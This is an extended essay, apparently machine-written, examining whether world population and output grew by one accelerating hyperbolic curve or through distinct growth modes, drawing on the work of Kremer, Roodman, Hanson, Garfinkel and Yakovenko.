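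The most serious bias comes from decay and erosion. Suppose a population stays the same size for 10,000 years, and each year a fixed share of its remaining traces disappears. Fewer traces will survive from the early years than from the late ones, so a curve of surviving traces by date will show exponential growth that never happened. *Correcting Temporal Frequency Distributions for Taphonomic Bias* (Surovell et al., 2009) estimated the losses by comparing dated volcanic deposits on land with the record of eruptions in Greenland's ice, where the layers survive much better. Any error in such a correction causes an error in the estimated growth rate.

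Excavation and dating add further distortions. Archaeologists search some places more thoroughly than others, and they often date later sites by their pottery or coins, which leaves fewer radiocarbon dates from periods with more people. Converting radiocarbon dates into calendar years can also create artificial peaks and troughs where the calibration curve is unusually steep or flat. Settled people also leave different kinds of remains from people who move around, so Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's work, doubted that the method can track population growth through a change in how people live, when it would be most useful.

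Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, Population Growth, and Statistical Analysis of the Radiocarbon Record*, used the radiocarbon record to compare foragers with farmers. They found that the foraging population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by about 0.04% a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Societies taking up farming elsewhere, including in Europe, grew at about the same rate. They concluded that a factor such as global climate or human biology, rather than the way people got their food, controlled long-term growth in this period.

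This conflicts with the usual view that farming made populations grow faster. Newberry cites skeletal evidence that births rose sharply after farming began, and a genetic study by Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) that found farming brought a fivefold increase in population growth. But more births need not mean faster growth if more people also died young. The genetic study also compares farmers' growth with that of much earlier foragers, whereas Zahid and colleagues compare it with that of foragers alive at the same time. Both results could be right if growth sped up for everyone after the ice age.

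Foragers can't have normally grown at 0.04% a year throughout the long slow start of human history. At that rate, a population doubles about every 1,700 years and becomes nearly 500 million times larger in 50,000 years. The foragers of Wyoming and Colorado also lived on a continent that people had settled fairly recently, where they may have had unusual room to grow.

Later work has cast doubt on such comparisons. Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Sum Things Are Not What They Seem*, argue that summed radiocarbon curves mix changes in the number of remains with uncertainty about each one's age. Fitting a growth rate to such a curve as though it showed population counts can therefore give misleading results. Garfinkel considers radiocarbon better evidence than Kremer's early figures, but he sees about a one-in-three chance that it is almost useless for distinguishing a gradual acceleration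 from a few sudden jumps.

Radiocarbon dating only reaches back about 50,000 years, because older samples contain too little radiocarbon to measure. It can't cover the first 250,000 years of our species.

### What genes record

Genetic evidence reaches much further back, but it measures effective population size rather than the number of people alive. The effective population size is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same genetic variation as the real one. In the ideal population, mating is random, numbers stay constant, and everyone has the same chance of leaving children. The effective size is usually much smaller than the head count, partly because children and old people don't breed and some adults have many more surviving children than others.

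When a population's size fluctuates, its long-run effective size is roughly the harmonic mean of its size in each generation, so small generations count for more than large ones. If a population has 10,000 breeding members for nine generations and 100 for one, its ordinary average is 9,010, but its harmonic mean is only about 917.

Geneticists estimate how the size of the breeding population changed over time by comparing copies of the same stretch of DNA. Any two copies descend from a single ancestral copy, and the number of mutations separating them indicates roughly how long ago that ancestral copy existed. In an ideal population of N people, each with two copies, two lines of descent traced back in time have a 1/(2N) chance of meeting in any given generation. Lines meet sooner in a small population, so an unusually large number of meetings in one period suggests that few people were breeding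 then.

Estimates of the long-term effective size of humanity are usually around 10,000, while Deevey's guess for 300,000 BC is a million. The two numbers are compatible because people whose descendants all died out leave no trace in living people's DNA, however numerous they were. For this reason, Roodman argues against using a genetic estimate of a bottleneck 2 million years ago as a population figure, since it covers only the breeding population from which people today descend. Newberry judges that genetic methods are still too crude to give useful world totals.

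In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people with a new method based on how many mutations are rare and how many are common. They inferred that our ancestors' breeding population fell to about 1,280 people around 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years. If they are right, our ancestors came close to extinction during the first interval of Kremer's table, where he has the population growing steadily from 125,000 to 1 million.

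Other geneticists soon disputed the result. Deng, Nielsen and Song, in *Previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 Kya is likely a statistical artifact* (2025), argue that the method itself produced the apparent crash. Cousins and Durvasula (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*. In a commentary published alongside the original paper, the archaeologists Nick Ashton and Chris Stringer pointed to signs of humans outside Africa in the same period, which suggests that any crash was not worldwide. The bottleneck is doubtful, and even a real one would not show how many humans were alive at the time.

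### How much the errors change the growth rates

The average growth rate between two dates is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later population to the earlier one, divided by the number of years between them. An error in one population figure therefore shifts the growth rates before and after it in opposite directions, with a larger effect on the rate for the shorter period. Kremer gives populations of 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Only the AD 1 figure varies in the table.

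| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC–AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1–1500 | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million (half) | 0.031% | 0.107% | 3.5 |
| 113 million (divided by 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.088% | 2.6 |
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% | 1.6 |
| 255 million (times 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.034% | 0.8 |
| 340 million (times 2) | 0.044% | 0.015% | 0.3 |

With Kremer's figure, growth is 1.6 times as fast after AD 1 as before. If the true population was one and a half times as large, growth slowed. The two rates are equal at about 231 million, which is only 36% above Kremer's figure and well within both HYDE's error band and the range of published estimates. So these data can't show whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500. Christiano is more sympathetic to continuous acceleration than Garfinkel, but he accepts that an error of this size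 would remove the evidence for it from this period. He still thinks the growth after 1500 supports continuous acceleration.

The same problem affects the period before farming. In Kremer's table, growth rises from 0.00030% a year before 300,000 BC to 0.00044% a year between then and 25,000 BC, which looks like the early part of an accelerating curve. That rise depends on the estimate that 1 million people lived in 300,000 BC. If there were 1.5 million, the rates become 0.00035% and 0.00029%, and growth slows down. To get 1.5 million, Deevey would only have needed to assume one person per 57 square kilometres instead of one per 83.

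The low average growth rate is much more certain. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there were only 1,000 people in 300,000 BC and 10 million in 10,000 BC. Even then, the population would have grown by an average of only 0.003% a year, doubling about every 22,000 years. Kremer's rate for the 10,000 years after farming began is about 12 times as high. No plausible correction to the early figures would close that gap, so growth was almost certainly much slower on average before farming than after it. But we can infer little from such a low average about how the population changed within the period.

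The population figures can't settle whether growth before farming was slow or zero. At one person per 21 square kilometres, Deevey's inhabited area would already have held 4 million people in 300,000 BC, as many as Kremer gives for 10,000 BC. Newberry reads HYDE and the atlas as showing a roughly level population before farming. The slow-start reading requires growth that was tiny but above zero, and that rose as the population did. Christiano agrees that zero growth before farming would undermine the idea of continuous acceleration, but he thinks slow growth is more likely than none.

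## Fitting one accelerating curve to the whole record

A curve fitted to the whole population series is less sensitive to errors than a growth rate calculated from two ancient figures, because one bad figure among thirty or more usually moves the curve only slightly. It is also a harder test of the slow-start reading, because if one rule governed growth all along, the same few parameters should fit population growth among foragers, farmers and factory workers.

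### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) were the first to show how well such a curve matched the population record, in *Doomsday*. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, shows that they used the same equation as the earlier worked example and that the best-fitting scale exponent was about 1. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks they probably chose this end date somewhat informally. With the date fixed, the curve becomes a straight line on logarithmic scales, which was easy to fit even with a slide rule.

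They had reason to expect the growth rate to depend on population size, though they had no economic model. If two isolated towns each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year, so exponential growth can happen without contact between people. But people compete for food and copy each other's inventions, and how much they do so depends on how many of them there are.

Time magazine quoted von Foerster's forecast that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death." It added that he didn't really believe the population would become infinite.

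### Kremer's regressions

Kremer extended the test to a million years. He divided the record into 37 periods and compared the population at the start of each with the average growth rate during it. He then used regression to find the straight line closest to these points. The line would be flat if growth had been exponential, but in his simple model it should slope upwards and pass through zero.

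The slope was 0.524, with a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty) of 0.026. Each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and the line accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The curve calculated in the earlier section from only the 1960 population and an end date has a slope of 0.495, so the two hyperbolas are almost the same.

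This close fit depends heavily on recent history. The eight periods starting in 1900 or later account for about three quarters of the variation in population that the regression uses. All the periods before 1800 have populations below 0.75 billion, so they lie close together at the left end of the line.

Kremer also ran a version that gave longer periods more weight, since good and bad centuries tend to cancel out over a long period. The slope barely changed, at 0.504. But the three periods before 10,000 BC cover 99% of the million years, so Deevey's guesses get nearly all the weight. Kremer argues that the error in percentage points matters most, and that growth was tiny then whatever the true populations were. He thinks his growth rate for 300,000 to 25,000 BC is probably closer to the truth in absolute terms than his rate for 1600 to 1650. This is a good defence of the claim that early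 growth was close to zero, but it doesn't help to distinguish very slow growth from none, because either would put the left end of the line at about zero.

Random errors in the population figures should work against Kremer's result. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Kremer also got upward slopes of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.82 from three other population series. These are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the compilers of such series borrowed from each other.

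Kremer then estimated the scale exponent instead of assuming it was 1. With long periods weighted more heavily, his estimate was 1.03, or 1.22 if he stopped at 1960. Without the weighting, the estimates were 1.43 and 0.91. He advises taking them "with a grain of salt", since a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

The population record alone can't be used to separate the effect of more people (ψ) from the returns to existing ideas (φ). To get values for both, Kremer assumed that technology now improves by 2% a year while population in the most advanced economies grows by 1%, and that this is a steady state. Together with a scale exponent of 1, these assumptions imply a φ of 0.4 and a ψ of 1.2. With these values, existing ideas help inventors somewhat, and doubling the number of people slightly more than doubles the flow of ideas. The calculation requires both exponents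 to have stayed the same since the Stone Age.

### Do the regressions hold without the industrial era?

Kremer knew that the modern figures might explain the whole pattern, so he repeated the unweighted regression on samples that ended at earlier dates. Population had a statistically significant effect in samples ending between 4000 BC and the second century, when the Roman Empire began to decline, and again in those ending in 1000 and 1100. The effect then lost significance for three periods because of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death. China's population fell from 115 million in 1200 to 86 million in 1300, and the plague killed about a third of Europe. After 1500 the effect was significant again, except in the period from 1600 to 1650, which included the Thirty Years' War and the fall of the Ming dynasty. When Kremer weighted long periods more heavily, the effect was significant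 at every date after 4000 BC.

He also found it in separate regressions for Europe, China and India. It was significant in India by 1600 and in China by 1750, which suggests that growth sped up before industry affected either population. However, these results rely on the guesswork in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. They also don't show that a region's own population caused its growth, since ideas travelled between all three.

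Kremer himself reports several weaknesses. His unweighted regression suggests that growth before 200 BC was faster than the line fitted to later data implies, which he tentatively attributes to the settlement of new land and to biological evolution. He finds no break at 1800 in the full sample, but he does find one when he ends the sample at 1960. The slowdown after 1960 probably offsets part of the earlier jump, so a single line fitted through both looks more stable than the data at either end justify.

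The most serious weakness is that the regression can't show on its own that the number of people caused growth to speed up. Adding a variable that simply grows exponentially with the calendar year, at a suitable rate, can leave population with no explanatory power. Kremer replies that few economic quantities grew that way over such a long time, and that his explanation has a theory behind it. The regression mainly rejects constant exponential growth, which few people would now defend for the whole of the past million years.

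### Adding chance to the curve

Kremer's method calculates growth as if there were no luck, then adds one random error per period, whether the period lasts ten years or 275,000. But the effects of luck compound over centuries. An early plague slows later growth by leaving fewer people, and an early invention speeds it up.

Roodman built a stochastic model, one in which chance acts at every moment and each shock changes the level from which growth continues. Informally, his equation is

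growth rate of GWP = s · Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP, s and B have the same roles as before, and δ is a steady gain or loss. In all his fits, δ was a small loss, like the drain discussed earlier. Running the equation many times from one starting point gives many alternative histories, such as one where somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early and one where nobody ever invents it.

To fit the model, Roodman calculated how probable each GWP figure was, given the one before it, and chose the parameter values that made the whole series most probable. In tests on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. The tests favoured his method because he generated the histories with his own model.

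He prefers the fit that starts in 10,000 BC and uses one figure per decade after 1950. It gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual GWP in 2019, half of the simulated histories reach infinity by 2047. For the series that goes back a million years, with annual figures after 1950, he gets a B of 0.52 and a median date of 2060. Both fits reject exponential growth.

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make the singularity avoidable, but in his preferred fit the probability that GWP never explodes after 2019 is about 1 in 10^69. That figure does not account for the chance that the equation itself has the wrong form.

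The preferred fit changes little when Roodman raises or lowers all the early GWP figures together, adjusting the older ones more. B stays between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date stays between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about a general bias in the ancient data, but less so about an error in a single figure, such as the one for AD 1.

Roodman's estimates of B for GWP are only about half of Kremer's for population, and when he fitted his model to population he still got only 0.56. Part of the difference probably comes from his data, which run to 2019 and so include five decades of slowing population growth.

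### Fits that start a million years ago

Roodman fitted his GWP model to four versions of the data. The estimated probability that humanity would take off at all differs greatly between versions.

| First date | Figures after 1950 | B | Starting GWP ÷ threshold | Chance of never taking off | Median explosion, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | annual | 0.52 | 0.65 | 97.8% | 2060 |
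| 1,000,000 BC | one per decade | 0.63 | 1.1 | 61.1% | 2041 |
| 10,000 BC | annual | 0.43 | 1.4 | 14.6% | 2073 |
| 10,000 BC | one per decade | 0.55 | 23 | about 1 in 6 billion | 2047 |

In the first row, humanity starts below the threshold at which growth balances the steady loss, so only unusual luck can save it. Of 99 simulated histories that Roodman plotted from this fit, one took off. In the last row, humanity starts at 23 times the threshold and is almost certain to succeed.

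The contrast between a 97.8% chance of permanent failure and near certainty of takeoff is partly an artefact of comparing the first row with the last, which differ in both the starting date and the spacing of the modern figures. With annual figures in both fits, moving the start from 1,000,000 BC to 10,000 BC lowers the chance of failure from 97.8% to 14.6%. With one figure per decade, it falls from 61.1% to almost nothing. The 61.1% and the 14.6% both have standard errors of more than 50 percentage points, so they are close to uninformative. The number of data points after 1950 strongly affects the estimated prospects of *Homo erectus* because the fit applies one rule to all time, so modern growth helps to determine the ancient threshold.

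Roodman offers two explanations for the 97.8%. The first is survivorship, meaning that the model may be roughly right, in which case takeoff was very unlikely, but only people in a history where it happened could write papers about it. The second is that the model is badly incomplete, "which surely it is". It has a single variable, so it can't represent how population and income keep each other in balance, and this makes it too unstable. All the simulated histories drift away from the actual one.

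Survivorship can explain why takeoff happened but not why it took so long. By Roodman's formulas, nearly nine in ten of the successful histories in the first fit take off within 250,000 years, and almost none take as long as a million.

The 97.8% also applies to a date long before the human lag began. By 300,000 BC, Kremer's table lists a population of 1 million, which Roodman converts to a GWP of $0.4 billion, about five times the threshold in the first fit. From there, the same formulas give a chance of less than one in a million that humanity never takes off, and a median wait of about 29,000 years. The preferred fit gives about the same wait, but modern humans actually waited about ten times as long.

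So Roodman's fits don't reproduce the human lag. The preferred fit gives a 300,000-year wait only if the population in 300,000 BC was almost exactly at the fit's threshold, about 170,000 people. With a B of 1, as in Kremer's simple model, the wait from 1 million people would be about 200,000 years, much closer to what happened. Feedback between people and ideas can therefore explain the lag without any special cause only if B is high, and Roodman's estimates are well below 1.

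Roodman suspects that language, which he dates to 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. Before then, he says in his plain-language account, a better way of making a handaxe may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who invented it. Afterwards, people could pass on almost any idea by talking. If that is right, the curve's parameters should differ before and after language, and fitting one curve to both periods is a mistake.

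This argument is reasonable, but it removes much of the appeal of the slow-start reading. If growth sped up because people acquired language, language was a missing ingredient. The feedback might still explain the last 40,000 years, but most of the human lag would need a different explanation. Starting the fit in 10,000 BC avoids this problem by leaving out nearly all of the lag.

### Where the curve misses

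The preferred fit also matches poorly within the period it covers. The table compares the growth rate the fit implies at the start of selected periods with the average growth that followed. The first row is outside the data used for the fit.

| Period | Fitted growth at the start | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000–25,000 BC | 0.0055% | 0.0004% |
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.016% | 0.005% |
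| 3000–2000 BC | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1500–1600 | 0.32% | 0.24% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The model allows for random variation, so no single observation refutes it. But modern observations miss its predictions in the same direction several times in a row. If the model were right, whether one observation fell above or below its prediction would not help predict whether the next one did, and Roodman's statistical test rejects that.

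Roodman also checked how well earlier data alone would have predicted each later figure. Using data up to 1700, he simulated many possible paths to 1820, and actual GWP in 1820 was higher than in 95% of them. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though he refitted the model each time to include the newer data. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 were all low compared with predictions made the same way.

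The recent shortfall makes the 2047 date hard to take literally. The formula reaches infinity by then only if the economy returns to the fitted curve at once, with growth of about 7% in 2019. Actual growth that year was a little under 3%.

Population has departed much further from its curve. The next table extends the worked curve, which ends on the same date as von Foerster's, and compares it with the figures Roodman uses.

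| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.6 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1990 | 5.5 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 2000 | 7.5 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 12.0 billion | 6.9 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 25.6 billion | 7.6 billion | 12.7% | 1.1% |

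The growth rate diverged from the curve long before the population did. It peaked in 1968, but the forecast still looked accurate to people who checked only the population total. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two follow-ups in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms notes that population was still ahead of von Foerster's forecast in 1994, halfway to doomsday and about a quarter of a century after the growth rate peaked. *End of the world in 2026?* compares the forecast with later data and dates their divergence to around 2000.

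The United Nations' 2024 projections put the world population at about 8.3 billion on the doomsday date, growing by a little over 0.8% a year. Kremer's regression line would give growth of more than 4% a year for a population of that size. *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve and moves the singularity to 2030, but it finds hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, so it is a competing account of the long record rather than a correction to this one.

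### Does the fall in fertility rescue the theory?

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Over the same decades, average income rose severalfold.

Kremer lists several reasons why richer parents might want fewer children. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially when women's pay rises relative to men's. Parents also spend more on each child's education, and support between the generations changes.

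In Kremer's extended model, population growth starts to fall once technology improves too fast for births to keep up. If population can grow by at most 2.1% a year, his regression line reaches that limit at about 4 billion people, the population of 1974. Growth actually peaked six years earlier, at 3.5 billion. The 2.1% comes from the historical record, so the calculation only shows that the limit, the regression line and the timing of the peak are consistent with each other. Kremer was also writing 25 years after the peak. He took the link between income and family size from existing studies, and assumed its overall shape instead of estimating it.

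In the extended model, technology should keep speeding up, at least for a time, while population growth slows, so income per person should grow faster. World income per person instead grew by 3.0% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 1.3% in the 1980s. Growth recovered to about 2.5% after 2000, still below the 1960s rate. World averages reflect poor countries catching up as well as new technology, but growth in income per person hasn't clearly sped up in the United States either. Roodman puts the average US rate since 1820 at 1.7% a year and describes it as remarkably steady.

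Kremer's model can accommodate this as well. If φ is below 1, growth eventually settles down, but the model doesn't specify how long the speed-up before that should last. Because φ and the response of births to income are both left open, the extension can fit an acceleration followed by almost any kind of slowdown. It plausibly explains why the 2026 forecast failed, and the fall in fertility with rising income is well documented independently of the theory. But the explanation is mostly fitted after the fact, since no one could have used the extension in 1960 to predict when the curve would fail.

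The failure after 1968 does little to weaken the theory as an account of foragers, who were never rich enough for income to reduce the size of their families. The bigger problem for prehistory is that the data that best support Kremer's simple model come from the twentieth century, which supplies most of the variation behind his regression line. The model's central assumption is that income per person stays fixed, but world income per person nearly tripled between 1913 and 1980.

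## Rival readings of the same record

The single accelerating curve runs above or below the recorded figures for long stretches. The data could be bad, but if the figures are roughly right, growth may have changed speed at a few particular times and been steady, or merely erratic, in between.

### Hanson's growth modes

Historians often divide the past into foraging, farming and industry. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, turned that division into a formula made up of growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. His data are 54 estimates of world output over 2 million years, expressed as the number of people that output could support at subsistence level.

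Hanson's simplest model treats the world economy as a sum of sectors that each grow at their own constant rate. The fastest-growing sector is at first too small to notice, but it eventually outgrows the others and determines the growth rate of the whole economy. Four sectors fit the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for his best hyperbola. One of the four, which doubled every 58 years, matches no familiar period. He suspects it appears only because a plain sum makes the change to industry too sudden.

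He therefore prefers a version with three sectors and an extra number, a, for each change of mode:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the output of the old sector and y is the output of the new one. If a is 1, the total is x + y. If a is very large, the total is close to the output of whichever sector is bigger, so growth jumps as soon as the new sector overtakes the old one. The change is slower the closer a is to zero.

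Hanson's estimate of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change to industry it is only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better farm tools. With these values, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way from the hunting rate to the farming rate. The same part of the rise to the industrial rate takes more than 400 years and is still under way.

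| Mode | Doubling time, four-sector version | Largest sector from | Doubling time, three-sector version | Largest sector from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson suggests that faster growth did not start earlier because a new growth mode may need a minimum scale. Farming, for example, might not work, or might not occur to anyone, until enough people live close enough together. In a variant of this explanation, each mode is a lucky discovery, and people in a larger economy make more attempts. Population size then still matters, but mainly for when the next mode begins.

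Kremer's own figures give the farming mode some support, although the early ones are largely guesswork. In them, population doubles about every 980 years between 5000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,140 years between AD 1 and 1500. Growth did not accelerate for 6,500 years after farming took hold, which Hanson's model predicts and a hyperbola does not.

The evidence for a steady hunting mode is much worse. Hanson had only three population figures up to 10,000 BC: 10,000 people 2 million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC, and 4 million at the end. They fit a constant growth rate very well, with a doubling time of about 221,000 years in the first interval and 247,000 in the second. But the first figure comes from genetics, so it counts breeding ancestors rather than everyone alive, and the second is Weiss's miscalculated estimate. The corrected estimate for 750,000 BC is more than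 twice the population in 10,000 BC, so the figures no longer show steady growth.

Hanson also used the pattern to project future growth. In his three-sector version, each new mode cut the doubling time by a factor of about 150 to 240. Another cut of that size would shorten it from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Only two of the three factors compare one economy with another. The third compares the growth of the hunting economy with that of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years.

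The timing is even less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of world output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings of each sector instead gives 2067 or 2075. When Hanson refitted the models to data ending in 1900, the four-sector version predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the version he prefers predicted 22-fold. In a revision from December 2000, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

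Both versions also overshoot recent growth, implying about 4.6% and 5.4% a year for the 2010s, compared with 3.5% in Roodman's figures. Both are still closer than the 6.0% from Roodman's preferred curve. But Hanson's versions each have eight adjustable numbers, so they ought to fit better than a hyperbola with two or three.

### Garfinkel's one-off transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel defends an alternative in which growth before industry may have been irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed in each era. Then, over a few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, something removed a barrier or started a new feedback loop, and growth became much faster. This account does not imply that the growth rate had been climbing for thousands of years.

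Energy is his most concrete example of a ceiling. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all the energy for making or moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Windmills and waterwheels helped, but nobody could store their power or send it elsewhere. Since plants need land, a society that doubled its workers and tools without adding land soon ran into diminishing returns, until coal removed much of that limit.

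The sources of growth also changed. Garfinkel concludes from his reading on China that much of its growth between AD 200 and 1800 came from larger markets, from turning marshes and hillsides into fields, and from new crops such as early-ripening rice and, later, American plants. New machines and techniques seem to have contributed much less. If so, Kremer's equation overstates the role of invention in the period it's supposed to explain.

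Kremer also has to explain why rapid growth began in Britain rather than China, which had about 30 times as many people and was about as advanced. China's technology hardly improved while Britain's was changing quickly. Kremer's answer is that schooling and institutions determine who can use shared ideas, but this also supports Garfinkel's argument. If institutions can determine where growth happens, they might also have determined when it began. South Korea's economy, for example, may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and population size doesn't explain the difference.

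Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen for one account of how the barrier fell. Expanding trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap. Expensive workers and cheap energy made it profitable to develop machines that replaced labour, and the industries that grew up around these machines paid for further research. Garfinkel doesn't commit to this account, but it shows how several changes could happen together because each helped cause the next.

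He also offers a thought experiment, which he admits is a little unfair, about a much larger Earth with as many people as today, all living as people did in 10,000 BC. If inventions get even slightly harder to find as technology advances, Kremer's theory implies that these foragers would soon improve their technology faster than we do, because they would have as many potential inventors and far more easy ideas left to find. Most people would expect the lack of writing, schools and transport to matter more.

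Garfinkel himself describes this reading as rather vague and inelegant. It also mostly covers the last few centuries of the human lag. For the time before farming, he guesses that human evolution and changes in climate and environment explain most of the variation in population. This guess is reasonable, but he gives no equation or date that would make it testable.

### Yakovenko's curve with a constant term

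In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) fits equations to population figures from 10,000 BC to 2023. His main tool is a plot of 1 divided by population. On this plot, hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1 appears as a straight line falling to zero, and a change in the feedback appears as a bend.

For the period before 1700 he uses this equation:

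growth rate = 1/T + N/C

N is the population, and T and C are constants. The first term gives the same percentage growth at any population size. The second is Kremer's feedback. Yakovenko finds that T is 2,800 years, the time in which the first term alone would multiply the population by about 2.7. That is growth of 0.036% a year, or a doubling about every 1,900 years. (His abstract gives T as 2,080 years, but the paper's other numbers are consistent only with 2,800.)

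With 4.5 million people in 10,000 BC, the feedback supplies only about 1% of the growth, so the curve is almost exactly exponential at first. Growth becomes visibly faster than exponential after 3000 BC, and the feedback overtakes the constant term in 1191, when the population reaches 390 million.

This curve reaches infinity in 3130 and would put today's population at only about 0.8 billion. From around 1693, the data instead fit a second curve of the same form, which reaches infinity in 2030. C is about a quarter as large in the second curve, so each additional person raises the growth rate about four times as much.

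Yakovenko therefore keeps much more of the feedback than his claim of hyperbolic growth "only after the year 1700" might suggest. He derives his equation from a loop between knowledge and population like Kremer's. He disagrees with the single curve over the constant term and the break in the seventeenth century.

He attributes the break to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose almost linearly with population, by about 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. This correlation is weak evidence about the cause, since more people burn more fuel whatever made their numbers grow. The timing is also a problem for his explanation. In the comments on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano doubted that fossil fuels match the dates of the acceleration, and Garfinkel said that coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century. Garfinkel thinks potatoes and maize from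 the Americas were a major cause of the earlier surge in population.

The fit will soon be tested. To keep the second curve from reaching infinity, Yakovenko rounds it off so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects a peak in the mid-2080s. Its projection for November 2026 is already slightly above his maximum, although the World Bank figures he uses are a little lower.

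The constant term in the growth equation matters more than the forecast for explaining the long slow start. Yakovenko's constant term is a gain, so even a tiny population grows, whereas the corresponding term in Roodman's fits is a small loss. Yakovenko considers an equation with a loss, which other researchers have used for cities, but rejects it because the world data show no threshold below which population collapses. However, those data start at 4.5 million people, far above the threshold of about 170,000 in Roodman's preferred fit, so they could hardly show one.

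The constant growth rate can't have applied to most of the long slow start. Projecting it back from 10,000 BC leaves only two people by about 51,000 BC. Either growth was much slower before 10,000 BC or disasters kept cancelling it. If Yakovenko is right about early farmers, something must have changed before his data begin.

### The exchange over Garfinkel's essay

Christiano defended a continuous but noisy acceleration, first on grounds of simplicity. A model with three exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it can fit almost anything fairly well. Even if the two kinds of model are equally likely, the probability of the three-exponential kind is divided among many more versions, so each deserves less belief. He added that the only reason to consider separate revolutions is a popular sense of history based on the kind of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts.

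Roodman agrees in the abstract of his study that economists can explain accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. Acceleration follows from most versions of the feedback between people, knowledge and growth, whereas constant growth needs a research process in which more people and more knowledge never raise the percentage growth rate.

Garfinkel answered that simplicity is only one consideration. He gives at least as much weight to what historians say about the period, the deep differences between industrial and farming economies, and the variation between modern countries. He would be surprised if one variable, some random noise and a few fixed numbers described the economy over 10,000 years. I think he has the stronger argument about causes, although complicated causes can still produce a total that follows a simple pattern.

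Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about the figures since 1500, the most reliable part of the record. Christiano said growth plainly sped up throughout this period, and that three exponentials fit it terribly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same, especially because industry spread unevenly from country to country. We can therefore learn little from these figures about whether growth had been accelerating in the 10,000 years before 1500.

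For that earlier period, Garfinkel fitted a scale exponent to the population figures up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1, includes 0 (exponential growth), and falls just short of Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

Christiano preferred to compare dates that are far apart. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold increase, which nobody thinks happened. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, which is far more believable.

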